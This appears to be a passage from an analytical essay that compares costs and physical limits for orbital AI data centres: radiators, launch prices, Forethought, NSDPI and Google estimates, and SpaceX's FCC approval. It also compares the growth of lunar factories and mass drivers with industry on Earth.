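Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. A satellite there circles the Earth about every hour and a half but almost never enters its shadow. The Earth's slight bulge at the equator turns the orbit once a year, so it keeps facing the Sun. Solar panels in this orbit produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the most detailed public comparison of costs. The satellites also need hardly any batteries, which make up 69% of the cost of a solar-only power plant on the ground.

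Lasers connect the satellites to one another, and lasers or radio send results to the ground. This works well for inference (running a finished AI model to answer requests) because one satellite can handle a request by itself. Training a large model is much harder because thousands of machines have to combine their results at every step.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) compares 8,000 server racks on Earth with 8,000 satellites that each hold one rack. Cables on Earth can carry 28,800 terabytes a second between one half of the network and the other, while lasers like those on today's satellites can carry about 10. Training needs one byte to pass between the halves for roughly every 500,000 operations, so the lasers would limit the satellites to 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The racks on Earth reach 2 × 10^21, 400 times as much.

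Faster lasers would close much of this gap. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, in which 81 satellites would fly within a kilometre of a central point. Over such short distances, each link might carry 10 terabits a second, a hundred times as much as van Berkel assumes. The satellites would then train about a quarter as fast as the racks on Earth. Google has sent 0.8 terabits a second over a short distance in a laboratory, but nobody has flown a cluster of satellites this close together.

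Chips in orbit also have to withstand radiation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to behave irregularly after a dose of 2,000 rad, and nothing failed permanently up to 15,000. Behind ten millimetres of aluminium, a chip in a low dawn-dusk orbit would absorb about 750 rad in five years. The beam also caused silent errors, in which the chip gave a wrong result without warning. The test implies about nine of these a year per chip in orbit. That rate hardly matters when chips are answering questions, but a training run on 100,000 chips would have about a hundred silent errors an hour, and the harm they would do is unknown.

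Nobody can replace broken parts in orbit, so when a chip fails, the solar panels and radiators that powered and cooled it go to waste. On Earth, a technician would swap the chip and the rest of the machine would keep running.

### The radiator for one satellite

People often cite cooling as the fatal problem for computers in a vacuum. The Stefan–Boltzmann law shows how large a radiator has to be. The first satellite planned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average. If the radiator runs at 330 K (57 °C), each square metre of an ideal black surface radiates

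5.67 × 10^-8 × 330⁴ = 672 W

Shedding 120,000 watts therefore takes 179 square metres of surface. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so a panel of 89 square metres would be enough.

A real radiator needs to be somewhat larger. Forethought assumes a white paint that radiates 92% as well as an ideal surface. The radiator also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth, which Forethought puts at 137 watts per square metre of panel.

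(2 × 0.92 × 672) − 137 = 1,100 W per square metre

120,000 ÷ 1,100 = 109 square metres

SpaceX's design has up to 110 square metres of radiators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. The match is good evidence that the design is physically sound, as long as that figure counts only one face of each panel. If it counts both faces, the radiators would have to run at about 113 °C, which is too hot for present chips. Even if it counts only one, the satellite's peak load of 150 kilowatts would heat the radiators to about 73 °C. Forethought thinks coolant above roughly 60 °C is impractical, so the computers might not be able to run at their peak for long.

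The International Space Station uses 422 square metres of radiator to shed 70 kilowatts. Its radiators run far colder, so each square metre sheds much less heat. They are also heavy, shedding about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought expects 175 to 360 watts per kilogram from thin carbon-fibre panels, but nobody has flown a large radiator that light.

The solar panels take up more area than the radiators. According to Quartz (2026), SpaceX's satellite would have 150 kilowatts of solar panels that produce 250 watts per square metre, which works out to 600 square metres. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips over the back of the solar panels and using the same area to shed their heat, which would save the weight of separate structures.

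### Forethought's cost comparison

The economic argument for orbit depends on cheap power. Forethought estimates that solar panels like those on SpaceX's communications satellites would cost $1,198 for each kilowatt of steady power and weigh 17.56 kilograms. If launching a kilogram costs p dollars, the kilowatt costs

$1,198 + 17.56 × p

On the ground, a solar plant with batteries and a backup gas turbine costs about $5,590 per kilowatt of steady power. A kilowatt in orbit would cost the same if the launch price were $250 per kilogram. At the launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought published its analysis in May 2026, it would cost $27,500.

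A whole data centre costs much more than its power supply. Forethought compared the five-year costs of three ways to build a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth and three ways to build one in orbit. The last column excludes the computing hardware, which costs $25.6 billion in every case.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Total, billions of dollars | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid | Ordinary cooling | 37.6 | 12.0 |
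| Earth, off-grid, cautious | Batteries cover all gaps in supply | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Earth, off-grid, favourable | Solar power with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, cautious | $250 per kg to launch | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, middle | $100 per kg, 17% less mass than on Earth | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, favourable | $50 per kg, 54% less mass than on Earth | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Computing in orbit becomes competitive when launch costs around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the price at the time. Even in the most favourable case, it is only 18% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, because most of the money goes on computing hardware.

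Forethought spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years, but writes off everything in orbit after five. It assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, based on a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, 38% of the chips (1 − 0.91⁵) would have failed after five years, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips. This may be slightly too cautious, because the share of failed chips would average only about 20% over the five years. But launch vibration and radiation could make chips fail faster than they do on Earth.

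The comparison also assumes that a gigawatt in orbit is equally useful for all computing work. Van Berkel's results contradict this, so the comparison applies best to inference.

Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will make up a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could account for much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, 18 rockets that each fly every six days lift about 4 GW in 2031. In its fast scenario, more than 10,000 launches a year place as much as 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030. These forecasts assume no transformative AI, so they are weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence could build there.

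### Why other estimates are higher

*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, estimates that one gigawatt in orbit would cost $135.6 billion over five years, compared with $16.6 billion on Earth, excluding computing hardware in both cases. The institute used a model built by Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, so its estimate is not independent of his work.

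The table compares its assumptions with Forethought's. Forethought does not list the mass of its satellites, so the mass figures here are inferred from the share taken up by the radiators.

| | Forethought, cautious | Forethought, middle | NSDPI, present | NSDPI, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price per kg | $250 | $100 | $1,600 | $30 |
| Mass per kilowatt of steady power | 44 kg | 35 kg | 45 kg | 12.5 kg |
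| Share of time in sunlight | 95% | 95% | 60% | 80% |
| Chips lost each year | 9% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Cost without computing hardware | $22.6 billion | $9.4 billion | $135.6 billion | $15.4 billion |

The two analyses nearly agree on the cost on Earth and on the mass of present satellites per unit of power. They disagree most about launch prices. At $1,500 per kilogram, Forethought's cautious case would cost about $100 billion without computing hardware, which is much closer to NSDPI's result. With the hardware included, it would cost about three times as much as a data centre on Earth. The consultancy BCG estimates that computing in orbit would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as on Earth today, and thinks it is unlikely ever to compete on cost.

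NSDPI describes its $1,600 per kilogram as the expected price of Starship, SpaceX's newest rocket, once it is fully reusable. That looks far too high. Forethought estimates $475 per kilogram even for a Starship discarded after one flight, and Google's researchers separately estimate $460. The 60% share of sunlight is also too low for a dawn-dusk orbit, and correcting it would reduce the number of satellites by more than a third.

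Even at a launch price of $1 per kilogram, NSDPI's estimate is still $58.9 billion, mostly because it prices satellite hardware at $22 per watt, a figure for communications satellites. Forethought puts panels at less than a dollar per watt, and its figures leave only about $7 billion per gigawatt for everything besides launch and computing hardware. A satellite built mainly for computing should cost less than a communications satellite because it needs fewer antennas, but Forethought's figure assumes mass production that nobody has started.

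Google's estimate looks more favourable because it leaves out the cost of the satellite itself and uses the rated power of new panels, before wear and other losses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divide a satellite's launch cost by its power and its five-year life. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, this comes to $810 per kilowatt a year, within the range of $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for electricity. They say their estimate is not a full economic analysis.

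They also explain how the price might fall to $200. SpaceX's prices have dropped by about 20% for each doubling of the total mass it has launched. At that rate, going from $1,800 to $200 would take nearly ten doublings, from 400 tonnes to about 370,000. With 200 tonnes per flight, this would require roughly 180 Starship launches a year until 2035. If SpaceX launched 72% less, the price would fall only to about $300.

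Some of the remaining difference is between what a launch costs SpaceX and what it charges customers. Google's researchers estimate that launching on a Starship flown ten times might cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram, but customers could pay up to $250 per kilogram if the company kept its highest estimated profit margins. Computing in orbit could therefore become profitable for SpaceX years before it does for its rivals.

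### The projects in December 2026

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio frequencies in the United States, approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million computing satellites. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The approval removes a legal obstacle, but it is weak evidence that anyone will build a million satellites.

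The satellites may orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Radiation is much worse at the top of this range. Forethought estimates 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year at 800 km even with shielding, so within two years a chip like Google's could reach the dose that disturbed the Google chip's memory. SpaceX would have to use thicker shields there or accept shorter lifetimes.

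The first model, AI1, would be 70 metres across and carry about as much computing as one current server rack. SpaceX's *Starmind* gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per tonne, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. That is ambitious, since Forethought expects solar panels alone to weigh 17.56 kilograms per kilowatt if they must still deliver full power after five years. If SpaceX achieves this, launching each kilowatt at $250 per kilogram would cost about as much as in Forethought's middle case at $100 per kilogram.

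SpaceX plans to launch the first of these satellites in 2027 and to begin making thousands of them at a Texas factory late that year at the earliest (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). It also plans 5 to 10 GW of data centres on the ground by 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called orbital data centres "ridiculous".

#### Starship

The plan depends on reusing both parts of Starship: the booster that lifts it off the ground and the upper stage that reaches orbit, called the ship. On 14 November 2026 SpaceX caught a returning ship at its launch tower for the first time, after a flight of 22.5 hours. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) reports that the booster from the same flight came down in the sea after a low-fuel alarm. SpaceX has caught boosters on three earlier flights and has twice reflown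 one, but it has not reflown a ship or reused either part quickly.

Forethought estimates what each level of reuse would do to SpaceX's cost:

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $19 |

Fuel and ground operations set a minimum of about $13. The catch in November was a necessary step towards reaching $93, but it didn't show how much repair the ship's heat shield will need between flights. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem.

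#### Other companies and China

Nine companies have announced large constellations, five of them American, but only SpaceX has FCC approval. Google plans to launch prototypes in 2027, and the start-up Starcloud has applied for about 80,000 satellites, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. Starcloud put a 60-kilogram satellite with one NVIDIA H100 chip into orbit in 2025. It eventually wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine, which would connect the chips by cable and avoid the limits of laser links but would require assembly in space.

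China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites, which have run Alibaba's AI model Qwen3. NSDPI regards the project as part of China's military strategy in space, so its operators may not need it to compete on cost. China's closest equivalent to Starship, the Long March 9, will probably not fly before 2030.

### What would settle the cost dispute

Measurements from the first satellites could replace many of these guesses. The launch cost matters most because it makes up more than half of NSDPI's estimate. To establish that cost, SpaceX would have to fly the same ship about ten times and show what it spends on repairs after each flight.

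The next quantity to measure is how many kilowatts a satellite delivers per tonne after several years in orbit, when its panels have worn. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon panels lose 8% of their output a year, while NSDPI assumes 2.5%. The price of a finished satellite without its chips would show whether the cost is closer to $22 per watt or a small fraction of that.

An operator can measure the rate of chip failures with a few hundred satellites. If 20% of chips failed each year instead of 9%, the middle case in Forethought's comparison would cost about $11.4 billion instead of $9.4 billion, excluding computing hardware. It would no longer be cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, and the operator would also have to buy more chips.

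Operators would also need to report how much useful work the chips do, since a cheap satellite is poor value if it spends much of its time waiting for data. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out that a design has to meet its targets for mass, cooling, communications, lifetime and cost together. Neither a light satellite that fails after two years nor a durable one that weighs three times as much would prove the economic case.

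### The power of a million satellites

A million satellites with 120 kW each would supply 120 GW for computing. That is 2.2 times the IEA's estimate for all data centres in 2025, and slightly more than the 114 GW it projects for 2030. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's newest hardware, 120 GW would run about 860 million human-brain equivalents, or roughly one for every nine people.

If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in orbit. Each would weigh about 1.7 to 2.1 tonnes, depending on whether SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne refers to average or peak power, so a year's replacements would fill 2,300 to 2,900 Starships. American regulators now allow 145 Starship launches a year, and SpaceX wants to reach 10,000 a year by 2030.

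One percent of the sunlight reaching Earth is still more than 14,000 times as much power as 120 GW. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the low dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing, which could match or exceed the world's present electricity supply. An industry that uses thousands of terawatts, like the one Shulman describes, would have to build much farther out.

Forethought estimates that the Earth fills about a quarter of a radiator's view in low orbit, so roughly a quarter of the waste heat would go back towards the planet. At 120 GW this is negligible. If heating of the Earth limited the amount of computing, low orbit would allow about four times as much as fusion-powered machines on the ground, which would release all their heat there.

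### Collisions, pollution and the night sky

SpaceX's Starlink network has about 11,000 satellites. Forethought found no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, although the satellites make more than 300,000 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions. It concludes that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the size of the fleet. That conclusion holds for micrometeoroids, but satellites also have to avoid each other, and the computing fleet would have about 90 times as many satellites as Starlink has now.

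Satellites flying in formation can avoid one another as long as they work. If 1% of a million satellites failed before their operators could steer them down, 10,000 dead satellites would drift through the same band of orbits. A collision between two of them would scatter debris that could hit others, and a long enough chain of collisions could make the band unusable. An AI that relied on low orbit would have as much reason as anyone to prevent such collisions.

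Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites simulations in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C and altered the ozone hole. Replacing a million satellites every five years would burn up 34 to 43 times that mass, and nobody knows what effect that would have. Operators could push old satellites into higher orbits instead, but this would take more fuel and leave more objects for other satellites to avoid.

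The American Astronomical Society opposed the approval because so many satellites would spoil observations of the night sky. Each would radiate more than 100 kilowatts of waste heat as infrared light, and radio telescopes already pick up stray signals from Starlink. Amazon and the satellite company Viasat also objected, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

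### Chips and fuel from the Earth

Orbital data centres would generate power and shed heat in space, but their chips would still be made on Earth. At Forethought's price, the computing hardware for 120 GW would cost about $3.1 trillion, or more than $600 billion a year if it lasted five years. Forethought expects chip supply to limit growth more than the number of launches does once Starship is cheap. SpaceX has warned investors that it can't yet secure enough chips, and it is building a chip factory with Tesla.

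For a superintelligence that ran its own factories, energy and time would matter more than dollar prices. A Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of oxygen and methane, roughly 1,000 tonnes of it methane, to lift 150 tonnes. Methane holds about 50 million joules per kilogram, so each kilogram of cargo takes about 330 million joules of fuel. At 14 kilograms per kilowatt, a satellite would have to run for about 55 days to produce as much energy as its launch used. The heat from the fuel would equal only about 3% of the energy the satellite's computers used over five years, so launches would do little to warm the planet.

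The delay matters more for growth. If the design works, thin solar film on the ground could generate as much energy as was used to make it in 2 to 12 days. An industry that could double its power supply every few weeks on the ground would therefore grow more slowly if it had to launch every kilogram from Earth.

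## Whether the Moon offers a faster or cheaper route

Factories on the Moon could build satellites without lifting every kilogram out of Earth's gravity. The Moon has sunlight, metals and silicon, but no industry. An AI building there would have to start from a few shiploads of machines, while on Earth it could start from existing industry.

### The energy needed to leave

A body's gravity weakens with the square of the distance from its centre. Adding up the work needed to lift one kilogram from the surface to a very great distance gives

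energy per kilogram = g × R

where g is the gravity at the surface and R is the body's radius. For the Moon this is 1.62 × 1,737,000, or about 2.8 million joules (MJ). For the Earth it is 9.82 × 6,371,000, or about 63 MJ, which is 22 times as much. Cargo that receives all this energy at the surface has to start at 2.4 km a second on the Moon and 11.2 km a second on the Earth.

The practical gap is larger, because rockets also have to lift their own fuel. Starship burns about 330 MJ of fuel per kilogram of cargo just to reach low orbit. An electric launcher on the Moon might need about 4 MJ to throw a kilogram clear of the Moon, allowing for losses and the carriage that holds the cargo. A satellite weighing 14 kilograms per kilowatt would take about 16 hours to generate the energy used to launch it from the Moon, compared with 55 days for a launch from the Earth.

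### Mass drivers

Most lunar plans launch cargo with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws it off the Moon without a rocket. The cargo rides in a carriage, and magnetic coils along the track switch on in turn to pull the carriage forward. At the end of the track, the carriage releases the cargo, which coasts away. The motor stays on the ground, so nearly all the mass that leaves is cargo.

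At a steady acceleration a, reaching speed v takes a track of length v² ÷ 2a. At ten times the Earth's gravity (10 g), reaching the Moon's escape speed would take a 29 km track. At 1,150 g the track would be 250 metres long, but a one-kilogram part would press on its mount as hard as a 1,150-kilogram part does at rest on Earth.

Launching cargo from a track is practical on the Moon because there is almost no air to resist it. At sea level on Earth, cargo leaving a track at 11.2 km a second would meet a pressure of about 750 atmospheres and intense heat.

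The physicist Gerard O'Neill designed the mass driver in the 1970s to throw small loads of soil to construction sites in space. *Mass Drivers. From the ones who actually made the real ones* (Smith, 2026) describes how its buckets would release their loads, slow down and circle back for more. O'Neill and his colleagues built working prototypes on Earth. The first reached 33 g, and the second repeatedly reached several hundred g. Smith, who writes for the Space Studies Institute, objects to calling a machine that launches whole satellites a mass driver. Soil can survive 1,150 g but a satellite with folded solar panels probably can't, so a lunar industry would have to build a gentler track many kilometres long, or throw raw material and assemble the satellites in space.

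*Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology* (Sonntag, 2026) describes a short, powerful mass driver with superconducting coils. It has a 147-metre barrel, weighs 372 tonnes and launches one tonne at a time. With 20 megawatts, it would fire every two minutes and launch 262,800 tonnes a year. Sonntag estimates that 55 Starship launches could deliver the machine and its solar panels.

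These figures are too optimistic in two ways. Each shot uses 1.82 billion joules, enough to accelerate the cargo and its carriage to at most 1.7 km a second. That speed is enough for a low lunar orbit, but leaving the Moon takes about twice the energy. The cooling equipment and power supply are also sized for one shot every two hours, and firing every two minutes would produce 60 times as much heat. Even so, a machine ten times as heavy could launch its own mass in about five days, so the idea still works, though the estimate of 55 launches no longer holds.

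### What lunar soil contains

Lunar soil, or regolith, is crushed rock, some of it volcanic. About 40–45% of its mass is oxygen bound to other elements, and about 20% is silicon. Aluminium makes up 5–15% and iron a similar share, with more aluminium in the bright highlands and more iron in the dark plains. The soil also contains plenty of calcium and magnesium, and in some places it is rich in titanium.

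The Moon has little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, which industry needs for plastics, lubricants and many chemical processes. Soil away from the poles contains around 100 parts per million of carbon, so extracting a kilogram would take about ten tonnes of soil. Copper is scarcer still, at around ten parts per million, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring.

Ice in dark craters near the Moon's poles would help because it contains carbon and nitrogen compounds as well as water, according to Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They warn that the supply is limited, so a growing industry would have to recycle these elements or fetch more from asteroids.

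The Moon also lacks the rich ores that running water and hot water formed on Earth. Handmer (2026), in *How to build a lunar mass driver*, notes that lunar rock resembles ordinary basalt. The metals in a tonne of basalt would be worth about $1,300, but the tonne sells for $20 as gravel because separating them takes so much energy. Lunar factories would have to extract metals from this kind of rock, which miners on Earth avoid doing.

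### Two weeks of night

The Moon turns once every 29.5 days relative to the Sun, so most places have about two weeks of light followed by two weeks of darkness. A flat panel at the lunar equator receives an average of 433 watts per square metre over the full day-night cycle, about twice as much as one at a sunny site on Earth. Supplying one kilowatt through the night takes 354 kilowatt-hours of storage. Today's lithium batteries with that capacity would weigh nearly 1.8 tonnes, about a hundred times as much as SpaceX's solar panels for the same power.

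Near the Moon's poles, the Sun stays close to the horizon, and some high ridges are in sunlight most of the time. Metzger and colleagues assume that factories there could run 70% of the time, compared with 40% closer to the equator. In their model, that difference makes the resulting industry more than ten times as large.

The ridges are small, so a large industry would outgrow them. A ring of upright panels at 85° latitude could then supply power, because about half of them would always be in sunlight. Joining them would take about 950 km of cable. Nuclear reactors are another option. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of a NASA study, suggests using spare solar power during the day to separate aluminium or magnesium from oxygen, then burning the metal in the oxygen at night.

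### Solar cells first, chips last

Frames, foundations and tracks would be the easiest things to make. Robots could melt soil into slabs and cast beams from iron or aluminium, and weak alloys would be less of a problem than on Earth because everything weighs a sixth as much.

Solar cells are harder to make, but lunar soil contains the main ingredients. A furnace can melt the soil and pass a current through it to release the oxygen, leaving metals and silicon. Other machines would purify the silicon and deposit it in thin layers, using the vacuum that factories on Earth have to create with pumps. Handmer reports that Blue Origin has made a working solar panel by a process of this kind, but that it is unclear how the panel's output compares with the energy needed to make it. An industry cannot double quickly if each panel takes years to generate that much energy.

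Advanced chips are the hardest part. A chip factory needs specialised tools, very pure materials, dust-free rooms and carbon-based chemicals. Lunar dust is sharp and electrically charged, and it clings to surfaces. Metzger and colleagues therefore leave chips until late in their plan, and expect the first ones made on the Moon to be much cruder than those made on Earth.

Rockets could easily carry chips from the Earth to the Moon, because chips weigh very little. The silicon processor in NVIDIA's H100 weighs about 1.5 grams and uses up to 700 watts, so the bare processors for a gigawatt of computing would weigh about two tonnes. Memory, circuit boards and packaging would add much more. But computing built on the Moon could then grow no faster than the Earth's output of chips.

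### Closure

A factory's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make, usually measured by mass. If the closure is C, each tonne of imported parts supports 1 ÷ (1 − C) tonnes of industry. At 90% closure that is 10 tonnes, at 99% it is 100, and at 100% the factory needs no imports.

The last few percent are difficult because each new part can require a new machine, which has new parts too. Freitas and Zachary (1981) point out that the list of parts stops growing only if each part adds, on average, less than one new kind of part. A factory also has to make enough of each part quickly enough.

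In one set of calculations, a self-copying lunar factory designed to use only 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of copies. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need almost three tonnes. All the designs could supply 90% of the material for their copies (90% closure) with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram, so importing the last tenth is a sensible way to begin.

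Importing the parts that lunar factories can't make would not work for an industry of planetary size. Freitas and Zachary's factory weighs 100 tonnes and uses 1.7 MW, or 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, lunar industry using 1,200 TW would weigh about 71 billion tonnes. If it could make 96% of that mass itself, it would still need 2.8 billion tonnes from Earth. SpaceX's most ambitious target is 10 million tonnes to orbit a year, so deliveries would take 280 years even if every tonne reached the Moon.

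### Studies of lunar factories

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a NASA working group calculated in 1979 that a 100-tonne lunar factory would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells if it could not copy itself. If it copied itself and so doubled every year, it would take about 13 years.

NASA's 1980 summer study produced the best-known design. Freitas and Zachary, who worked on it, describe a 100-tonne "seed" that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig soil around the edge, extract its elements with acid and cast or cut the parts. After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

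They thought its output could reach 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years. This assumes that all the seeds would work together on one copy at a time, so N seeds would build the next in 1/N of a year and the industry would double about every eight months. If each seed built its own copy, the industry would double only once a year, and output after 18 years would be about 13 million tonnes a year, some 300 times less. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well the machines can share work.

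The team also assumed the main inputs. It chose a factory mass of 100 tonnes partly because NASA could imagine landing that much, and picked a doubling time of one year as a trial value. O'Neill and his colleagues had estimated 15 to 107 tonnes for factories that would copy only part of themselves. The study shows that the masses and flows of material are roughly consistent, but it is poor evidence that such a factory would double in a year.

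*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* also proposed a series of tests on Earth. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Later versions would make other products, then build from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) notes that nobody had yet built a self-replicating factory. It suggests that people on Earth operate a simpler lunar factory remotely and send it the most complicated parts.

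#### Starting with cruder machines

Metzger and colleagues propose landing a small set of equipment on the Moon instead of a complete factory. This first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. It builds a second generation that is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, because the early alloys are poor. Later generations improve until the sixth can make everything, including its own chips. People on Earth operate the robots at first, despite a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds.

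In the slower of two modelled cases, landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over roughly 20 years produces 156 tonnes of industry. In the faster case, landing 41 tonnes produces as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 humanoid robots. The faster case assumes printers that each make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial rate, each generation of machines could take up to ten years. Casting parts in moulds would be much faster, and Shubov notes that most industrial machines can produce their own mass in a few days.

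Metzger and colleagues then assume that the industry triples every year. Their fifth generation uses 10^15 joules a year, an average of 32 MW, so the industry would reach 1,200 TW about 16 years later. This extrapolates from early growth in a spreadsheet to nearly 40 million times the power, and nobody has tested even the first generation on the Moon.

### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX now describes lunar industry as part of its business. In February 2026 Musk wrote that lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year, according to Universe Today. In a talk that month, quoted in *Musk Embraces the Moon*, he said that launches from Earth might add 100 to 200 gigawatts a year and eventually a terawatt, but that to go beyond that "you have to go to the Moon".

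*Pure insanity* (Gerut, 2026), a Fortune article on the company's August call with investors, reports that robots would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and build most of each satellite, while chips and some other parts would come from Earth. SpaceX launches about 2,500 tonnes a year and is aiming for a million. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, called the plan "pure insanity" but expects Musk to carry it out. Another former employee, Ryan Westerdahl, said Musk's dates are usually wrong by a few years.

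SpaceX has no factory or mass driver on the Moon. Its IPO prospectus says a lunar presence "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth", according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* points out that the same prospectus warns that the technology is at an early stage.

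Musk's target is enormous even for an automated industry. At 14 kilograms per kilowatt, 500 TW of satellites would weigh 7 billion tonnes, and launching that mass in a year would take 27,000 of Sonntag's mass drivers. At Forethought's price, the computing hardware would cost about $12,800 trillion, more than a hundred times annual world economic output. Most of the difficult work would still happen on Earth if the chips came from there.

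### Whether the Moon would be cheaper

Handmer argues that the Moon would do little to reduce the cost of computing in space, because chips account for most of it. At a launch price of $500 per kilogram, launch is about 5% of a satellite's total cost, so even free transport from the Moon would save no more than that.

Handmer estimates that one Starship can carry satellites that generate 15 MW. Launching a terawatt a year would take about 67,000 flights, or one every eight minutes. Airlines already operate about 100,000 flights a day, and a year of Starship launches would use less fuel than the oil the world uses in a week. Handmer concludes that a lunar mass driver becomes worthwhile only if demand grows beyond this scale and limits on launches from Earth make them very expensive.

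Launch energy alone would not force an AI to use the Moon, even for satellites with 1,200 TW of power. These would weigh about 17 billion tonnes, and launching them from Earth to low orbit over ten years would burn fuel at an average rate of 18 TW. That is close to the world's present energy use but only 1.5% of the satellites' output. It would also take about 31,000 Starship flights a day. The exhaust might badly damage the upper atmosphere, so an AI that had to protect the Earth would have a stronger reason to use the Moon.

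### Six doublings against 27

The Earth's main advantage is that its industry is already large. That industry needs 5.9 doublings to grow from 20 TW to 1,200 TW. A lunar seed that used 10 MW would have to grow by a factor of 120 million, which takes 26.8 doublings. If both started together, lunar industry would have to double about 4.5 times as fast to reach 1,200 TW at the same time.

On the American schedule described earlier, with a slow start and later doublings every 14 months, the Earth would reach the target in about 11 years. The table shows how quickly different lunar seeds would have to double to match that time.

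| Power of the lunar seed | Doublings to 1,200 TW | Speed needed, compared with the Earth | Doubling time needed to arrive in 11 years | Time if it doubles once a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kW (Metzger and colleagues) | 34.1 | 5.8 times | 3.9 months | 34 years |
| 1.7 MW (Freitas and Zachary) | 29.4 | 5.0 times | 4.6 months | 29 years |
| 10 MW | 26.8 | 4.5 times | 5.0 months | 27 years |
| 1 GW | 20.2 | 3.4 times | 6.6 months | 20 years |
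| 100 GW | 13.6 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months | 14 years |

Lunar industry would face no weather, neighbours or planning laws, and the vacuum would help with some processes. But it would have poorer ores, less carbon and water, abrasive dust, and machines that could shed heat only by radiation. Davidson and Hadshar expect the technology to double about once a year on Earth, and it is hard to see why it would double four or five times as fast on the Moon.

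If the Earth and the Moon both had a doubling time of weeks, both would reach 1,200 TW sooner, but the Earth would still get there first. At one doubling a month, the 10 MW lunar seed would reach 1,200 TW about 21 months after the Earth did.

The 20 TW figure also assumes that an AI can use all of the world's industry. An AI that controlled a thousandth of it would start with 20 GW and need 15.9 doublings. A 10 MW lunar seed would then have to double only 1.7 times as fast. So the Moon is a more serious alternative for an AI that controls little of Earth's industry, provided it can still get its machines launched.

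#### Sending more machines from Earth

A larger seed saves time, but each tenfold increase in size saves only 3.3 doublings. Sonntag estimates that landing 100 tonnes on the Moon takes 11 Starship launches, ten of them to carry fuel. A 10 MW seed with the same mass per kilowatt as NASA's design would weigh 590 tonnes and take about 65 launches. Sending 1 GW would take about 6,500 launches, fewer than the 10,000 a year that SpaceX wants to reach by 2030, and sending 100 GW would take about 650,000.

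An AI should send the machines to the Moon as early as possible if they multiply faster there than on the Earth. If they multiply faster on the Earth, it would get more lunar industry by leaving them there to multiply and shipping some of their output later.

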